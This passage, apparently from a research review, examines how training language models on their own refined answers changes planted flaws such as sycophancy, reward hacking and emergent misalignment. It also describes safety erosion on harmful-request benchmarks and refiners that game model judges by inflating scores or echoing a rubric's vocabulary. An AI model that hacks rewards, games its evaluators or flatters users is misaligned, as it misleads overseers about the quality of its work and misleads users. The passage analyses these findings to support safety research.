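The change in sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged over the five methods that train on the model's own answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Across all five smaller models, the average rise was 4.2 points. If these figures cover the same runs, the base Llama model accounts for 4.0 of those points, and the other four models rose by only about 0.3 on average. The large average increase therefore comes mainly from one model, although sycophancy also failed to decline in most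 runs of the other four.

Instruction tuning gave no comparable protection against the other flaws. It also didn't prevent the drop in reward hacking, which was 16.0 points in the base model and 14.9 in the tuned one. Africa and Mani still recommend safety-testing tuned models after this kind of training, because the protection may depend on how a developer tuned them.

### Refinement or ordinary self-training

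Training a model on any of its own answers might change its flaws, even without refinement. To test this, Africa and Mani trained four of the smaller models on single unrefined answers. They used *greedy* answers, generated by taking the most probable token at every step.

| Flaw | Change with greedy answers (points) | Change with self-refinement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −11.6 |
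| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −5.3 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +7.8 |

More than half of the reduction in reward hacking may therefore not come from refinement. For sycophancy, the averages suggest that refinement matters, since greedy answers left it almost unchanged. But sycophancy declined in 6 of the 20 runs with greedy answers, only a slightly higher share than the 6 of 27 with self-refinement, and the difference between the two methods was not significant in matching runs.

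The two methods also differed in randomness. Self-refinement starts from a greedy draft but samples the refined answer at a temperature of 0.6, which allows less probable tokens. Africa and Mani argue that the greedy draft partly addresses this difference, but the policy trains on the refined answer, not the draft. Training on unrefined answers sampled at the same temperature would be a better control.

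In another experiment, an independent reward model chose the best of several answers for training. Sycophancy declined in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points. Using a separate model to choose the answers therefore didn't prevent the rise, perhaps because the reward model also gave higher scores to agreeable answers.

The researchers also took a Llama-3.1-8B model with planted reward hacking and replaced some of its training answers with answers from other models. When half of the answers came from the original unflawed 8B model, the reduction in reward hacking grew from 19.5% to 39.0%. (This original model was the instruction-tuned version according to the main text, but the base version according to the appendix.) When half came from the 70B instruction-tuned model, the reduction shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%.

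These figures are presumably relative changes, because the stated rate before training was 22.78% and could not have fallen by 39 points. The two starting figures, 19.5% and 24.9%, should measure the same thing, since neither set of answers contained any replacements. The 5.4-point difference between them gives an idea of the noise, and the effects of the replacements are considerably larger.

Answers from an unflawed model helped, as expected, but answers from a larger model did harm, which is more surprising. One explanation Africa and Mani offer is that the larger model's answers were too unlike the flawed model's own. This fits the earlier finding that policies learned more from edited versions of their own drafts than from answers GPT-5.5 wrote from scratch, but the audit didn't measure how predictable the answers were to the policy.

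### Harmful requests

The audit also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more harmful help. (One passage in the appendix states the reverse, but the caption beside it matches the benchmark.) The average score rose from 0.003 before training on the models' own answers to 0.113 afterwards. It rose in 489 of 494 runs, including runs where the planted flaw declined.

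The starting score is so low that it may partly reflect damaged models instead of good refusals, because a model that can't write a useful answer can't help with a harmful request either. The training method with the lowest StrongREJECT score after training, 0.015, also scored 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Some of the increase could therefore come from models regaining general ability.

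Damage of that kind can't explain a similar result from models with no planted flaw. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, started with 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4 that gave safe answers to 20 harmful prompts. They added a harmless remark such as "Excellent" to each prompt, had each model answer, and trained it to give the same answer without the remark. The updated model then wrote the next answer. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4.

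The training answers were safe at the start, but each update changed the model that generated the next ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the model moved away from its initial behavior mostly in the first few tokens of an answer, which often determine whether it refuses. They suggest that the remark shifts those tokens slightly and that repeated training amplifies the shift. Compliance did not rise in the same way when the added text was "Do not help with my request".

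When feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals replaced the fixed remark, compliance still rose, from 31% to as much as 64%. Harmless prompts chosen for their predicted effect on safety caused the problem, but random harmless prompts did not. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase was greater in larger models.

These figures overstate what a typical run would produce, because the researchers excluded models that wrote nonsense in more than 5% of their answers, then picked the checkpoint with the highest harmfulness scores on a validation set. The remark also contained no useful correction. The experiment shows that safe targets can lead to an unsafe policy when the policy keeps rewriting them, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary corrections have this effect.

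### Stable and brittle flaws

Africa and Mani propose that a flaw survives self-refinement if the model shows it consistently, and fades if it appears only in some versions of an answer. In self-refinement, the model answers twice under different instructions. A consistent flaw would appear both times and so enter the training data, while an inconsistent one would often disappear in the second answer.

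They considered another explanation for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ shows the flaw. If $S_{\max}$ is the highest of $k$ scores, the probability that the chosen answer shows the flaw is

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})].$$

Suppose half of the answers get a high score and half get a low one, and the flaw appears in 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the others. Choosing the best of three picks a high-scoring answer 87.5% of the time, which raises the flaw's rate in the training data from 50% to 57.5% and would make the flaw worse.

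In the audit, however, the score was usually almost unrelated to the flaw. In one case, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across ten bands of scores, so selection could have changed the rate in the training data by just a few points. Training on a single answer with no selection also reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a broader difference between the training answers and the model's usual answers. This difference could explain why training changes a flaw, but it doesn't predict whether the flaw will grow or shrink, so they also need the idea of stability.

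Their most direct evidence for it comes from comparing the training answers that 8B and 70B Llama models gave to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers tended to follow a template of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from guessing test cases to repeating questions to raise a count.

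This comparison doesn't quite test the explanation, because it measures how much two models differ, not whether one model keeps its flaw when it revises an answer. The sycophancy problems were also all of one kind, while the reward hacking tasks were varied, so the answers might have differed in variety even if both flaws were equally stable.

Emergent misalignment is another difficulty for the explanation. Africa and Mani define it as coherent, broad misbehavior, yet it declined in most runs, and they count it among the brittle flaws. Without a separate measure of its stability, they come close to calling the flaw brittle because it declined. One clue they offer is that training mainly removed borderline answers and affected the most harmful ones less.

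The results also varied with model size. In all ten runs with 70B models, reward hacking rose, by an average of 23.0 points, and emergent misalignment fell, by an average of 22.2. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit loopholes more coherently, which would make the flaw stable. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it. Ten runs from two related models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

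Anchoring may be a simpler explanation for the sycophancy. The refiner sees the user's wrong answer and a draft that confirms it, so the prompt contains the mistake twice. Hiding the draft, or asking the flawed model to refine a draft that corrects the user, would help distinguish anchoring from stability.

The planted flaws may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. About 20 arithmetic problems were enough to plant sycophancy, and the result may be more uniform than a habit picked up from millions of conversations. The audit didn't include models trained to deceive, so it doesn't show whether deception would survive. Africa and Mani's explanation predicts that it would, because they expect deception to be a coherent flaw.

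GPT-4o judged the answers for sycophancy and emergent misalignment, so its errors affect the results. For emergent misalignment, the researchers varied the cut-off for a harmful answer, and the flaw declined in at least 96% of runs at every setting. The cut-off therefore made little difference in the 75 runs they checked, but those runs may not be representative, because the flaw declined in only 72% of the full set.

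### Gaming a model judge

The judges in these audits only evaluated the final model. When a judge also guides the refinement, the refiner can learn to raise the judge's scores without improving the answer. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He et al., 2024) showed that this can happen within a single conversation, without any training.

One study used GPT-3.5 as both judge and author to revise 23 college application essays. As judge, it scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay. This repeated for five rounds. Human annotators scored the essays using the same criteria. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The annotators agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw no such progress in depth, detail or style.

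A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and human scores was also clear when judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but it was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. There were few essays, so the lack of a significant gap is only weak evidence that separate histories solve the problem. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human ratings of its later essays rose.

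Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that self-refinement made six models favor their own output more, even as the output became more fluent. This bias was smaller in larger models and when models received accurate outside feedback.

Newer tests suggest that the problem persists with better models. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) uses 748 tables with known contents, so it doesn't need human ratings. A model regenerated each table for eight rounds with feedback from a judge. Some of the new versions were better, but the judge's scores were a poor way to identify them.

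A refiner can also earn a higher score just by using the judge's vocabulary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own prompt in this way. The judge then accepted 80.0% of its explanations, up from 23.1%, but its precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

Higher scores sometimes reflect real improvement. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers gave revised research papers higher scores, and a human check of 22 pairs of papers was consistent with those scores. However, the annotators checked only whether the revisions had dealt with the reviewers' criticisms, not whether the papers were better overall. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) found that a judge's agreement with a patent attorney depended on which quality they were assessing, so a rising score may be informative about one aspect of a text and misleading about another.

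Training can make the gap between score and quality a lasting part of the policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical questions with a rubric as the reward. Three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, judges of the same kind preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric left out things that mattered, so applying it correctly didn't close the gap.

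One remedy is to correct the criteria as well as the answer. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flawed instructions or rubrics in 50–70% of cases, and letting them criticize and revise the criteria typically reduced this exploitation by over 90%. Developers can also study a judge the way Africa and Mani studied policies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in the judge so they can identify when a policy starts to exploit them.
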